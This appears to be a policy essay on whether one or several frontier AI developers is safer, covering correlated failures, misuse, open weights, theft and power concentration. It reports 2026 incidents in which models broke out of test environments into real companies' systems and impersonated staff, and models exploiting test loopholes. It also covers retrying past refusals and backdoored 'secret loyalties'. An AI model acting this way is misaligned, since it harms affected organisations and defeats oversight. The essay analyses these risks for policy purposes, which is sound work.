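Frontier developers train similar models on similar data and hire researchers from one another, and many depend on the same chip supplier. Pressure to hurry can also raise every developer's risk at once.

Developers also rely on similar safety tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If this behavior comes with greater capability, it will affect every developer that reaches the frontier.

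Gray Swan's figures show that failure rates differ widely between models, but not whether the failures are independent. Two models with very different failure rates can still fail in the same scenarios. If one model fails 13 of 25 scenarios and another fails only one of those 13, the second model never fails alone. Measuring the correlation would require results for each scenario, and even those would provide little evidence about catastrophes if catastrophes have different causes from reward hacking.

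### The incidents of 2026

Better evidence comes from a series of accidents in 2026, when models from four American developers got into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The first accident to become public involved several OpenAI models, which escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July.

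Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The incidents affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed. All six runs involved test environments from Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several developers. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that they did.

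On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also reached a real website during one of Irregular's tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports a similar case at Meta. In the last case to emerge, Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

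OpenAI's August statement covers a second outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute deliberately gave models internet access and identified 19 events in which they went beyond the test. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions in an incident the institute reported the same day.

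| Who ran the test | Developers whose models went out of bounds | When the cases became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | July |
| Irregular | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google | July to September |
| UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic, OpenAI | August |

This table shows seven failures when counted by developer, but three when counted by tester. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* goes further, saying that the four developers' disclosures all refer to one underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. It adds that most frontier models could easily have broken into the real target, so the episode reveals little about any particular model.

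That account is open to doubt. Anthropic describes three incidents, each in a different fictional scenario. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that Irregular also links internet access to many different incidents at several organisations, and quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who found "a lot of marketing spin" in Irregular's post. Irregular has a commercial reason to blame one mistake rather than several. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company declined in August to say whether any other clients were affected. Still, the developers agree in their own accounts that unintended internet access in Irregular's tests was a common cause.

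Merging the four developers would not have removed that cause, because the merged company could have hired Irregular too. If each developer had used a different tester, and each tester independently had a 10 percent chance of making such a mistake, there would have been a 34 percent chance of an accident at one or more developers, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of accidents at all four. With one shared tester, both chances would have been 10 percent.

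The shared mistake also doesn't explain everything that followed. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, so most models with the same opportunity stayed within the test. Anthropic's models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 concluded despite the signs that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

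Mythos 5's behaviour in the government test is harder to blame on the tester. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic found, in a later review, that it was very difficult to turn the model away from an attack once the attack had begun, even when the company told the model it was dealing with real people. Some of the risk therefore seems to come from the model and some from the conditions of the test, as in the example where developers share only half of their risk.

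The incidents can't show how strong the correlation is. Their timing makes it look stronger than it is, because Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April but was discovered only when another company's accident prompted a search. A developer that tests less or doesn't disclose its incidents would not appear in the table. The incidents also did limited harm, and a catastrophe might depend on flaws that none of these tests exposed.

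Incidents continued after mid-2026. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October, during a test by another outside company, Trajectory Labs. AI agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. Replacing one tester with several spreads the risk of a mistake, but each new tester has to learn how to contain the models.

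### The unilateralist's curse

Some accidents begin with a decision that most people in the industry would have opposed. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting, which many others could have done but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to explain a general problem. N actors can each take a step that affects everybody, and all of them want what is best for everybody. Each estimates the step's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is really harmful and each actor has a probability p of wrongly approving it, the chance that somebody goes ahead is:

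P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In one of their examples, the true value is −1 and the actors' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor wrongly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time, but with four actors the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. The most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and that actor is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group, even if nobody is selfish or reckless.

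The curse follows the same formula as draws from an urn but describes a different danger. In the urn model, each developer builds its own system, which might fail. The curse concerns a single step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, that would do the same harm whoever took it. More actors make it more likely that someone misjudges that step.

The result depends heavily on who has to agree. In the table below, five actors judge a release independently, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time, whether the release is harmful or beneficial.

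| Who decides | A harmful release goes ahead | Nobody makes a beneficial release |
|---|---|---|
| One actor, with no others | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Five actors who decide separately are about four times as likely as one to make a harmful release, but less than a tenth as likely as one if they decide by majority vote. Changing the decision rule can therefore matter more than changing the number of actors, and a merger that left the decision to one person would be more dangerous than five developers bound by a majority vote. If all five must agree, however, one mistaken veto stops a release that would have done good. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

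Voting works this well only if the voters make separate mistakes. If each of the five actors has a 10 percent chance of error, and half of that comes from a test they all trust, the chance of a harmful release under majority vote rises from 0.9 to 5.1 percent. When any one of them can release alone, the shared test lowers the chance from 41 to 27 percent, so independent judgment makes it more dangerous to let each developer decide alone.

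No such vote exists for frontier AI, and rivals might abuse one by blocking each other's products. A regulator or an independent panel would have less reason to do so. Actors can also protect themselves without a vote by demanding stronger evidence when many others could take the same step. In one version of the model, where typical values and errors are both of size 1, each of two actors should go ahead only if it estimates the value at 0.54 or more. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. But this requires goodwill, and a company that profits from a release may lower its threshold instead.

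The curse is also milder when someone can undo the step. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their principle. Their model assumes that people are as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic. If most people are instead too cautious about new ideas, someone who ignores them will often do good, and having more independent actors is an advantage. This is a fair objection to using the curse as an argument against innovation in general. It is weaker for a step that could cause extinction, because history can only include mistakes that humanity survived.

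### Learning from one another's accidents

Having several developers can also make each of them safer, because one developer's disclosure can lead another to find a fault that affects both. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. This led Anthropic to begin its review two days later. Anthropic found its three incidents within another day and told Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models.

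When more teams look for a flaw, at least one of them is more likely to find it. If each has a 50 percent chance of spotting it, a lone team misses it half the time, but five independent teams all miss it only about 3 percent of the time. This helps only if the team that finds the flaw tells the others, and if the teams don't all look in the same places.

If failures are independent, five developers are as safe as one with a 4 percent risk only if learning from one another cuts each developer's risk by about four fifths, from 4 percent to 0.8 percent. If all their failures have the same cause, extra developers add no risk of this kind, and any learning reduces the risk.

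At present that learning depends mostly on goodwill. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, finds that existing rules don't reliably ensure that incidents are reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety across the industry. Californian officials said that the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules don't require an independent investigation.

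Companies may also be slow to admit what they know. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, but the public didn't learn about Google's case until mid-September. That month, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A law requiring every company to report such accidents promptly would capture more of the benefit of having several developers, without relying on one of them to make an embarrassing disclosure first.

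Outside evaluators can spread lessons as well as mistakes. Irregular's error reached four developers because all four used it, but for the same reason Irregular could warn all of them. The evaluator METR has worked on OpenAI's Hugging Face investigation and discussed a review of Anthropic's incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will also assess safety inside OpenAI, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. If METR overlooks a kind of risk, both OpenAI and Anthropic could overlook it too. Having each developer use several evaluators with different methods would reduce that danger and still let each evaluator compare companies.

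### One project as a single point of failure

In the urn argument, one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. People who prefer several projects often assume instead that well-behaved systems would help detect and contain one that goes wrong. A careful developer might also find a better alignment method and share it, or produce evidence of danger convincing enough to change how the others behave. The table compares the two assumptions, using the same 4 percent risk for each developer.

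| What it takes to cause a catastrophe | One developer | Five, independent | Five, half the risk shared | Five, all the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one system fails | 4% | 18.5% | 11.6% | 4% |
| Most of the systems fail | 4% | 0.06% | 2.0% | 4% |

If one system's failure is enough to cause harm, five independent developers are more than four times as dangerous as one. If most of the systems have to fail, a lone developer is more than 60 times as dangerous as five, because there is no second system to fall back on. Shared causes of failure shrink both differences. If half of each developer's risk comes from shared causes, a lone developer is only twice as dangerous as five when most systems have to fail.

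Today the second row is probably closer to the truth for most accidents. People noticed and stopped the models that misbehaved in 2026, sometimes months late, and the damage was limited. The first row becomes more plausible as AI systems grow powerful enough to do irreversible harm before anyone can respond, especially if attack is easier than defence. Having several developers could therefore be safer for some years and more dangerous afterwards, with no clear sign of when that changed.

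A single project could reproduce some of the advantages of having several. It could train systems by different methods, hire outside evaluators and have one team look for faults in another's work. But its director could cancel any of these if they became inconvenient, whereas a company cannot order its competitors to stop looking for faults in its systems.

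## Misuse: who can obtain dangerous capabilities

Misuse depends on who can use a dangerous system, and the number of developers doesn't determine that. Only a handful of companies build the leading AI systems, but according to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use them every week. By contrast, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic offers its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

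Suppose that one person in a million would use AI to attempt mass murder if a system would help. A single developer with 700 million users would serve about 700 such people. Ten developers that each approved 5,000 users would serve 50,000 people in total, and probably none of them would attempt mass murder. In this example, ten developers are safer than one because they are stricter about whom they serve. But if even one of the ten were careless about whom it approved, a would-be murderer could still get access.

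### Weakest link, total effort and best shot

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes three ways separate efforts can combine to protect a community. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines everyone's protection. Under the summation rule, the total does, and under the best-shot rule, the largest does.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer security and illustrates them with a city's defences. The city's survival depends on total effort if the strength of its wall comes from the combined work of its builders. It depends on the weakest link if attackers can climb over the lowest section, and on the best shot if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

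To see what the number of developers does under each rule, give every developer a random score for care between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The average results are:

| Developers | Weakest link | Total effort | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 5.0 | 0.91 |

Adding developers reduces protection under the weakest-link rule and increases it under the other two. Varian finds the same pattern when people choose their own effort and some find it harder than others. But if everyone is identical, the number of people doesn't affect protection under the weakest-link rule. A tenth developer reduces weakest-link protection only if it is less careful than all the other nine. Closing seven of the ten developers at random would raise the lowest score from 0.09 to 0.25 on average, while requiring all ten to score at least 0.5 would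 raise it to at least 0.5.

The figures for total effort are probably too optimistic, because developers can leave the work to one another. In Varian's model, when identical people each choose how much effort to make, their total effort is the same however many of them there are.

The temptation to leave work to others also depends on the rule. Hirshleifer argued that voluntary effort falls less short under the weakest-link rule than under the best-shot rule, and the experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported this. Anyone who slackens in a weakest-link group loses protection too, whereas in a best-shot group everyone can wait for somebody else to act. This offers limited reassurance about AI because it assumes that every member wants the protection, and a developer may not care much whether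 hackers use its model.

Nobody knows how good a safeguard has to be to stop a competent terrorist. In experiments reported in *All It Takes Is One* (2021), uncertainty about how much effort was needed especially harmed weakest-link groups, because others could not make up for one person's low contribution. Non-binding pledges improved these groups' chances of success.

Varian's analysis of liability also favours a common minimum. In weakest-link systems, a court does better to set a standard of due care and hold liable only those who fall below it, because making a careless party pay for all the harm is not generally enough to produce the right level of effort.

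### Refusals, weights and defences

Refusing dangerous requests is mostly a weakest-link problem. If ten chatbots could help plan an attack and nine refuse, the attacker will use the tenth. But a careless developer doesn't matter if its model is too weak to help, so the attacker is limited to the most capable model that will assist. If the best model scores 100 and refuses, but another scores 80 and agrees, the attacker gets 80, and the refusal still withholds the other 20.

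Something like this happened with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI), found the model significantly less capable than the newest frontier models. But The Decoder reported that the model's safeguards did not block offensive cyber operations.

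The same rule applies to protecting a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. A thief needs only one copy and will prefer to steal it from the least secure developer whose model is good enough.

Defence is more complicated because it has several stages. Finding software flaws depends largely on total effort, since teams that search different programs find different flaws. Writing a fix is closer to best shot, because one good patch can serve every user. Installing it is a weakest-link problem, because a single unpatched computer may let an attacker into a whole hospital's network. More AI developers could help find and fix flaws, but they wouldn't make hospitals install updates sooner. If Hirshleifer is right about best-shot goods, companies will underinvest in fixes that benefit everyone, which is a reason for governments to pay for some of them.

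### Four ways a capability spreads

With paid access, the model stays on its developer's computers, so the developer can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban customers or withdraw the model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. A merger between developers would not by itself make these checks stricter.

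**Open release** permanently removes those controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and share copies that nobody can monitor. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the institute's tasks, but the institute got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers have used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

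Once one company has published the weights of a model with a given capability, another open model of the same quality adds little danger. Merging four cautious developers would therefore do little to prevent misuse if a fifth published its weights.

Some Chinese developers have become more cautious about releasing their models. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Alibaba has since withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, while Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models' offensive abilities before release. DeepSeek announced in December that it might also withhold weights. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that DeepSeek may do so when a model reaches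 a "red line" for cyberattacks, chemical or biological threats, harmful manipulation or loss of human control, unless the company has documented a margin of safety. DeepSeek's own experts apply the policy, and there is no evidence yet of how strictly they will apply it.

People can obtain dangerous capabilities through **theft**, which gives them a working copy against the developer's wishes, or through **independent rediscovery**, which requires no leak. When GLM-5.3 came close to the leading American models, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggested the simplest explanation was that Z.ai is very good at its work. In an older essay for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal observes that large organisations make most of the progress at the frontier, but smaller teams soon reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources.

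Developers can also train a model on a better model's answers. This method, called distillation, lies somewhere between paid access and rediscovery. Companies find distillation hard to prevent without inconveniencing honest customers. Konwinski recounts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen answers to users who seemed to be training rival systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

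### How far open-weight models trail

As with one company's lead over another, release dates turn the gap into months. On general capability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index, up from an estimate of three months in October 2025. Estimates for hacking skills are mostly longer:

| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
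| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer attacks on simulated networks. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than an older Claude that was already behind the frontier when it came out.

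AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders. The institute made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly, and it warns against applying its results to anything but cyber skills. A four-month lag in hacking is not evidence of how soon an open-weight model could help somebody make a virus.

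The estimates also describe only past gaps between open-weight and closed models. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI's results don't predict how long open-weight models will take to match them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six or seven months for GLM-5.3, a newer model than any AISI tested. If that gap is counted back from the model's August release, GLM-5.3 matched the frontier of early 2026, before those jumps.

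A model's price can matter as much as its skill to a criminal who wants to attack thousands of targets. One of AISI's long runs cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The weaker model may still be attractive because it can make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus.

### What a few months are worth

Even if a merger produced a single frontier project whose systems no customer could misuse and no thief could steal, outside developers who stayed four months behind and kept publishing their weights would make every dangerous capability public four months after the project developed it. Having fewer frontier developers can prevent misuse during that lag, but preventing it afterwards requires restraining the developers who follow them too.

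Bergal's essay describes a more extreme version, in which very many people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Caution by a few leading companies would not solve that problem.

Slowing the frontier could make the lag disappear. If the leader stopped for six months and followers four months behind continued at the same speed, they would overtake it. Followers that depend on the leader's published methods or on distillation would slow too, though perhaps not by as much. The complete openness that ends the race in Gan's model would also reduce the lag almost to nothing. To control misuse for longer, a government would need to limit every developer whose systems passed some absolute level of danger, including those well behind the frontier.

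A short lag is still valuable if defenders can finish their work in time. Suppose defenders get the new capability immediately and need D months to protect themselves, while attackers have to wait L months for an open-weight version. Defenders are then exposed for D − L months, or not at all if L is greater than D.

| Time defenders need | Exposure with a 4-month lag | Exposure with a 7-month lag |
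|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | None |
| 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 36 months | 32 months | 29 months |

Web browsers are near the top of this table. Anthropic studied 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and found a median gap of 19 days between a fix appearing in the public source code and reaching users in a new release. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had early access to Mythos. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla completed about 14 months' worth of fixes in 30 days.

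Even 19 days can be too long. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each before users received the update, since a fix shows attackers where to look. Most organisations are slower than Mozilla, and Anthropic notes that businesses typically take many weeks or months to repair a vulnerability.

Biological threats probably belong near the bottom of the table, because vaccines can't be distributed as quickly as software updates. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A delay of a few months would help defenders less against biological threats, and keeping the capability out of open-weight models altogether would matter more.

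### Would one project be harder to rob?

Merging the frontier developers would give thieves fewer targets. Forethought points out that a single Western project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably the best protection the US government could offer. If each of five companies had an independent 5 percent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 23 percent. A merged project only as secure as each of those companies would reduce that to 5 percent.

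But a single project would also be a more valuable target. Foreign governments might attack it harder and sooner, before its security was ready. Some weaknesses, such as the number of employees somebody could bribe, grow with the size of an organisation, so a very large project might be easier to break into than several small ones. In the numerical example, the merger would backfire if these changes raised the chance of theft at the single project above 23 percent. It could backfire even at a lower chance, since the thief would get a better system.

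Varian's model of a contest between an attacker and a defender helps explain why the answer is so uncertain. In the model, the attacker gives up if the defender has the lower ratio of the cost of effort to the value of winning. Suppose a unit of effort costs the defender 1 and the attacker 3, and winning is worth 10 to each. The ratios are 0.1 and 0.3, so there is no attack. If a merger makes winning worth 50 to both, the ratios fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and the attacker still gives up. But if the merger makes the weights five times as valuable to the attacker and no more valuable to the defender, the defender's ratio stays at 0.1 while the attacker's falls to 0.06, so the attacker keeps trying. This could happen because a company that loses a copy of its weights still has the original.

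Forethought concludes that a merged project's weights would be harder to steal but more attractive to thieves, and it cannot say which effect is larger. It thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker groups than to stop China, which has the skill to attempt a difficult theft and would have even more reason to try. It also expects that the US government could provide or require strong security at several companies, which would achieve much of the security benefit without a merger.

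How much a theft matters also depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Criminals who steal a frontier model get it perhaps four to seven months before they could have downloaded something similar. Those months matter more to a government in a race, because they may be the entire lead.

### Restrict access, or prepare for its spread?

One policy is to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from the public. Its supporters can point out that nobody can reverse an open release, and that attackers often adapt faster than their victims. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. China's commerce ministry has proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. But the White House's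 voluntary reviews reportedly exclude open models, so they miss the route to dangerous capabilities that developers can control least.

The alternative is to assume that capabilities will spread and to prepare society to withstand them. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. Because attackers can modify open-weight models, they are unlikely to rely on closed ones, where companies can watch and block them. Restrictions on closed models would then mostly hurt defenders. Saxe recommends making closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, and releasing open-weight models more aggressively.

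The attack on Hugging Face gives this argument some support. The company defended itself with open-weight models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones, according to an executive quoted in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Any list of approved defenders will leave out some who turn out to need help.

Konwinski accepts that AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to a few private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. He wants a publicly and philanthropically funded "research commons" with its own computing power and access to the best models. More independent researchers could then look for mistakes, as they do in medicine and aviation. The proposal would put more people to work on defence, but if the commons published everything, it would also give dangerous models to everyone.

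Saxe's case is strongest for software, where the same tool can find a flaw and help to repair it. It is weaker for people who cannot act on what the tool finds, such as a hospital with old equipment and no security staff. Saxe says skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, which suggests that AI adds little to what they can do, but this reasoning does not apply to unskilled attackers. The case extends to biology only if vaccines, air filters and disease surveillance improve about as fast as the means of attack.

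Developers can combine the two policies by giving defenders a head start before a wider release. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 by letting selected security partners test the model first. Its two-week delay was shorter than the 19 days a typical Firefox fix took to reach users in Anthropic's study, and much shorter than most businesses need.

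## The dangers of too few developers, and the case for and against one project

When a developer keeps a dangerous AI system away from criminals, the people with access can do things that nobody else can. If there are only one or two developers, that group could be very small. Its members might use their advantage to seize control of a country or, without breaking any law, to make the rest of the world depend on them.

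### How a small group could take power

A coup normally needs many soldiers to obey the plotters and many officials to keep the government running, and it fails if enough of them refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about how a small group could use AI to seize power. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, the plotters would no longer need people who might refuse.

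The plotters would have a better chance if nobody else had a comparable system. Hadshar and Davidson also compared one Western AGI project with several, in a note for Forethought, and argued that a single project could more easily keep its best systems to itself. A company that won't sell its best model loses customers to a rival that will, but a lone project has no such rival, so everyone else might have only much weaker AI.

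One reader objected that people could wait a few more years for the benefits. Davidson replied that he was worried about the imbalance of power between those with access and those without, which could have long-term effects. Selling access widely stops a developer from getting too far ahead of everyone else, but it could also give a terrorist access.

A developer could also build a secret loyalty into its systems, meaning a hidden bias towards the interests of its leaders or another small group. The system might give officials advice that subtly favours the group, or contain a backdoor that lets the group take control. Few people have the skill to find such a flaw, and many of them work for AI developers, which would become a single employer after a merger.

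Rivals are an imperfect safeguard against secret loyalties, because they can test only the systems that a company lets them use. Competition may even make the problem worse, since, as Forethought concedes, a chief executive in a fierce race would find it easier to justify moving fast without proper checks.

Fewer developers would probably also mean closer ties between each developer and the government. A president has limited time to spend on AI companies, and a single project would get all of it. The project would also gain access to the state's other resources, and it and the government, which might have restrained each other, would become less independent. However, having several developers doesn't guarantee that power is divided among them. A commenter on Forethought's note expects the US government to take control of AI companies without merging them, using existing laws or emergency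 powers. If that happened, the companies would all take orders from the president and would offer little protection against him or her.

Leaders who start out well-meaning might not stay that way. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, suggests that power corrupts mainly by insulating people from the social pressures that keep most of us decent. A project that expects to become very powerful may also attract people who want power. Everyone else would live at the project's mercy, which the essay argues is bad even if the project is benevolent, just as slavery is bad even under a kind master.

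The danger of a coup is linked to the danger of losing control of AI. In a reply to *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argues that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. If so, concentrated power also makes losing control of AI more likely, and anyone who treats the two dangers as alternatives will underestimate the risk of having a single developer.

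### Forethought's verdict

In Forethought's comparison, "Western" mostly means American, and centralisation means either merging all the projects or shutting down all but the leader. According to the note, a single project would probably reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much, because its own teams might race each other and rules could restrain racing between separate companies. The note reaches no conclusion on whether a merger would make the race with China better or worse. It argues with more confidence that a merger would concentrate power, though how much is uncertain.

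Hadshar and Davidson's tentative case against a merger therefore depends on the risk that it would concentrate power. They are surer of a weaker claim, that nobody should be very confident a merger would be good.

The note's argument depends mainly on three predictions: China would speed up if the United States merged its projects, regulation could restrain several projects, and checks inside a single project would not be strong enough. The note supports these predictions by reasoning about incentives and institutions, with little direct evidence. It also lists the failure of each one as a way its conclusion could be wrong.

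### Would China speed up?

A country with a large lead has less reason to race because it can slow down later without falling behind. Speeding up American AI development could therefore reduce racing, if it increases the American lead. A merger of several companies might do this by pooling their computing power.

Suppose American developers would reach AGI in 12 months and Chinese developers in 18. The table shows how a merger could change the lead. All the figures are invented.

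| Effect of the merger | US reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| US 25 percent faster | 9.6 months | 18 months | 8.4 months |
| US and China both 25 percent faster | 9.6 months | 14.4 months | 4.8 months |
| US 10 percent slower | 13.3 months | 18 months | 4.7 months |
| US 10 percent slower, China 25 percent faster | 13.3 months | 14.4 months | 1.1 months |

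If both countries speed up by the same percentage, the American lead shrinks, because China has further to go and so saves more months. With these numbers, a merger that made the United States 25 percent faster would increase its lead only if China sped up by less than about 15 percent.

China might well respond that strongly. The US government would struggle to hide a merger of its leading AI companies, and would probably justify it to voters as a way to beat China. Forethought suggests China might merge its own projects more efficiently, try harder to steal American models, or slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a worse possibility, in which a country attacks first because it expects a single rival project to take over the world.

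But China may not have enough chips to speed up much, as Forethought acknowledges. China could also respond to rapid American progress whether it came from one company or several. Only the additional response that a merger would provoke counts against merging, and that could be small if China were already going as fast as it could.

A larger lead would also help only if the United States used it. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause, even when it was far enough ahead to do so safely.

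The race with China also complicates the argument about power. If separate companies would put the United States far enough ahead that it could dominate China, a slower merged project might divide power more evenly between the two countries. Forethought gives this possibility little weight because it depends on several uncertain conditions.

### Would a merged project be slower?

Some people think the main benefit of a merger is that it would slow AI development a great deal. A reader of Forethought's note called this the most important consideration missing from the note, because slower progress would give researchers more time to solve alignment.

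The history of government projects doesn't settle whether a merger would have that effect. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was centralised and fast, but it didn't replace a group of competing Western bomb projects. Nuclear fusion may be a closer comparison. In the same discussion, one reader argued that fusion research slowed drastically after supporters of very large tokamaks, doughnut-shaped reactors that hold hot gas in a magnetic field, won most of the government money. Other designs then got little attention for decades. Another reader replied that fusion first needed better magnets, materials and electronics, so the difficulty may have led to centralisation rather than the other way round.

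If the first reader is right about fusion, a merged AI project might be good at scaling up known methods and bad at finding new ones. That weakness would slow it down a lot only if progress towards AGI depended on new ideas.

Davidson calls the case for slowing down reasonable, but he doesn't favour bureaucracy that slows everything indiscriminately and makes a project less competent. Safety research also needs competent management. Forethought wants developers to be able to slow down specifically between human-level and superintelligent AI, when safety work would be especially valuable.

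If a foreign rival is close behind, an early delay also uses up time that the leader might want later. In the fourth row of the table, the merger delays American AGI by 1.3 months and shortens the lead by the same amount. That delay is worthwhile only if a month of safety research now is more valuable than a month with a nearly finished system to study. Without a serious rival, the delay doesn't use up any lead, and the argument for a slow project is much stronger.

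### Rules for several projects, or checks inside one

Separate companies could avoid much of the danger of a race if a government restrained them all. Forethought thinks this is "pretty feasible", but admits that good regulation is hard, particularly for such new risks. One critic of Forethought's note expects regulation to go badly. He adds that any regulation that worked would amount to centralisation, because a central body would decide who could train which models and when.

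A regulator that can forbid a company to train a model has a great deal of power, but unlike a single project, it doesn't own the most capable AI system in the world. The regulator could abuse its position by favouring one company. Unless somebody stopped it, a single project could do that and also use its own AI to attempt a coup.

Such a project might have a board, outside inspectors, and rules against political lobbying or investing in the media. The government could also make it sell access through competing companies. Forethought doubts that these limits would last, because they would depend entirely on policy. The project could ignore its inspectors if it persuaded or overpowered the people who appointed them. Competition restrains companies whatever the government thinks, because a company that treats its customers badly loses them to its rivals.

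Competition might not last. If one company used AI to automate its own research, it could pull so far ahead that its rivals no longer restrained it. Several developers would still exist, but one would hold most of the power.

Good regulation and a well-run project also depend largely on the same government. This weakens the argument that Washington should merge the companies because it can't regulate them, since a government that regulates badly may also run an AGI project badly. It equally weakens the argument that regulation is safer because officials would abuse a single project.

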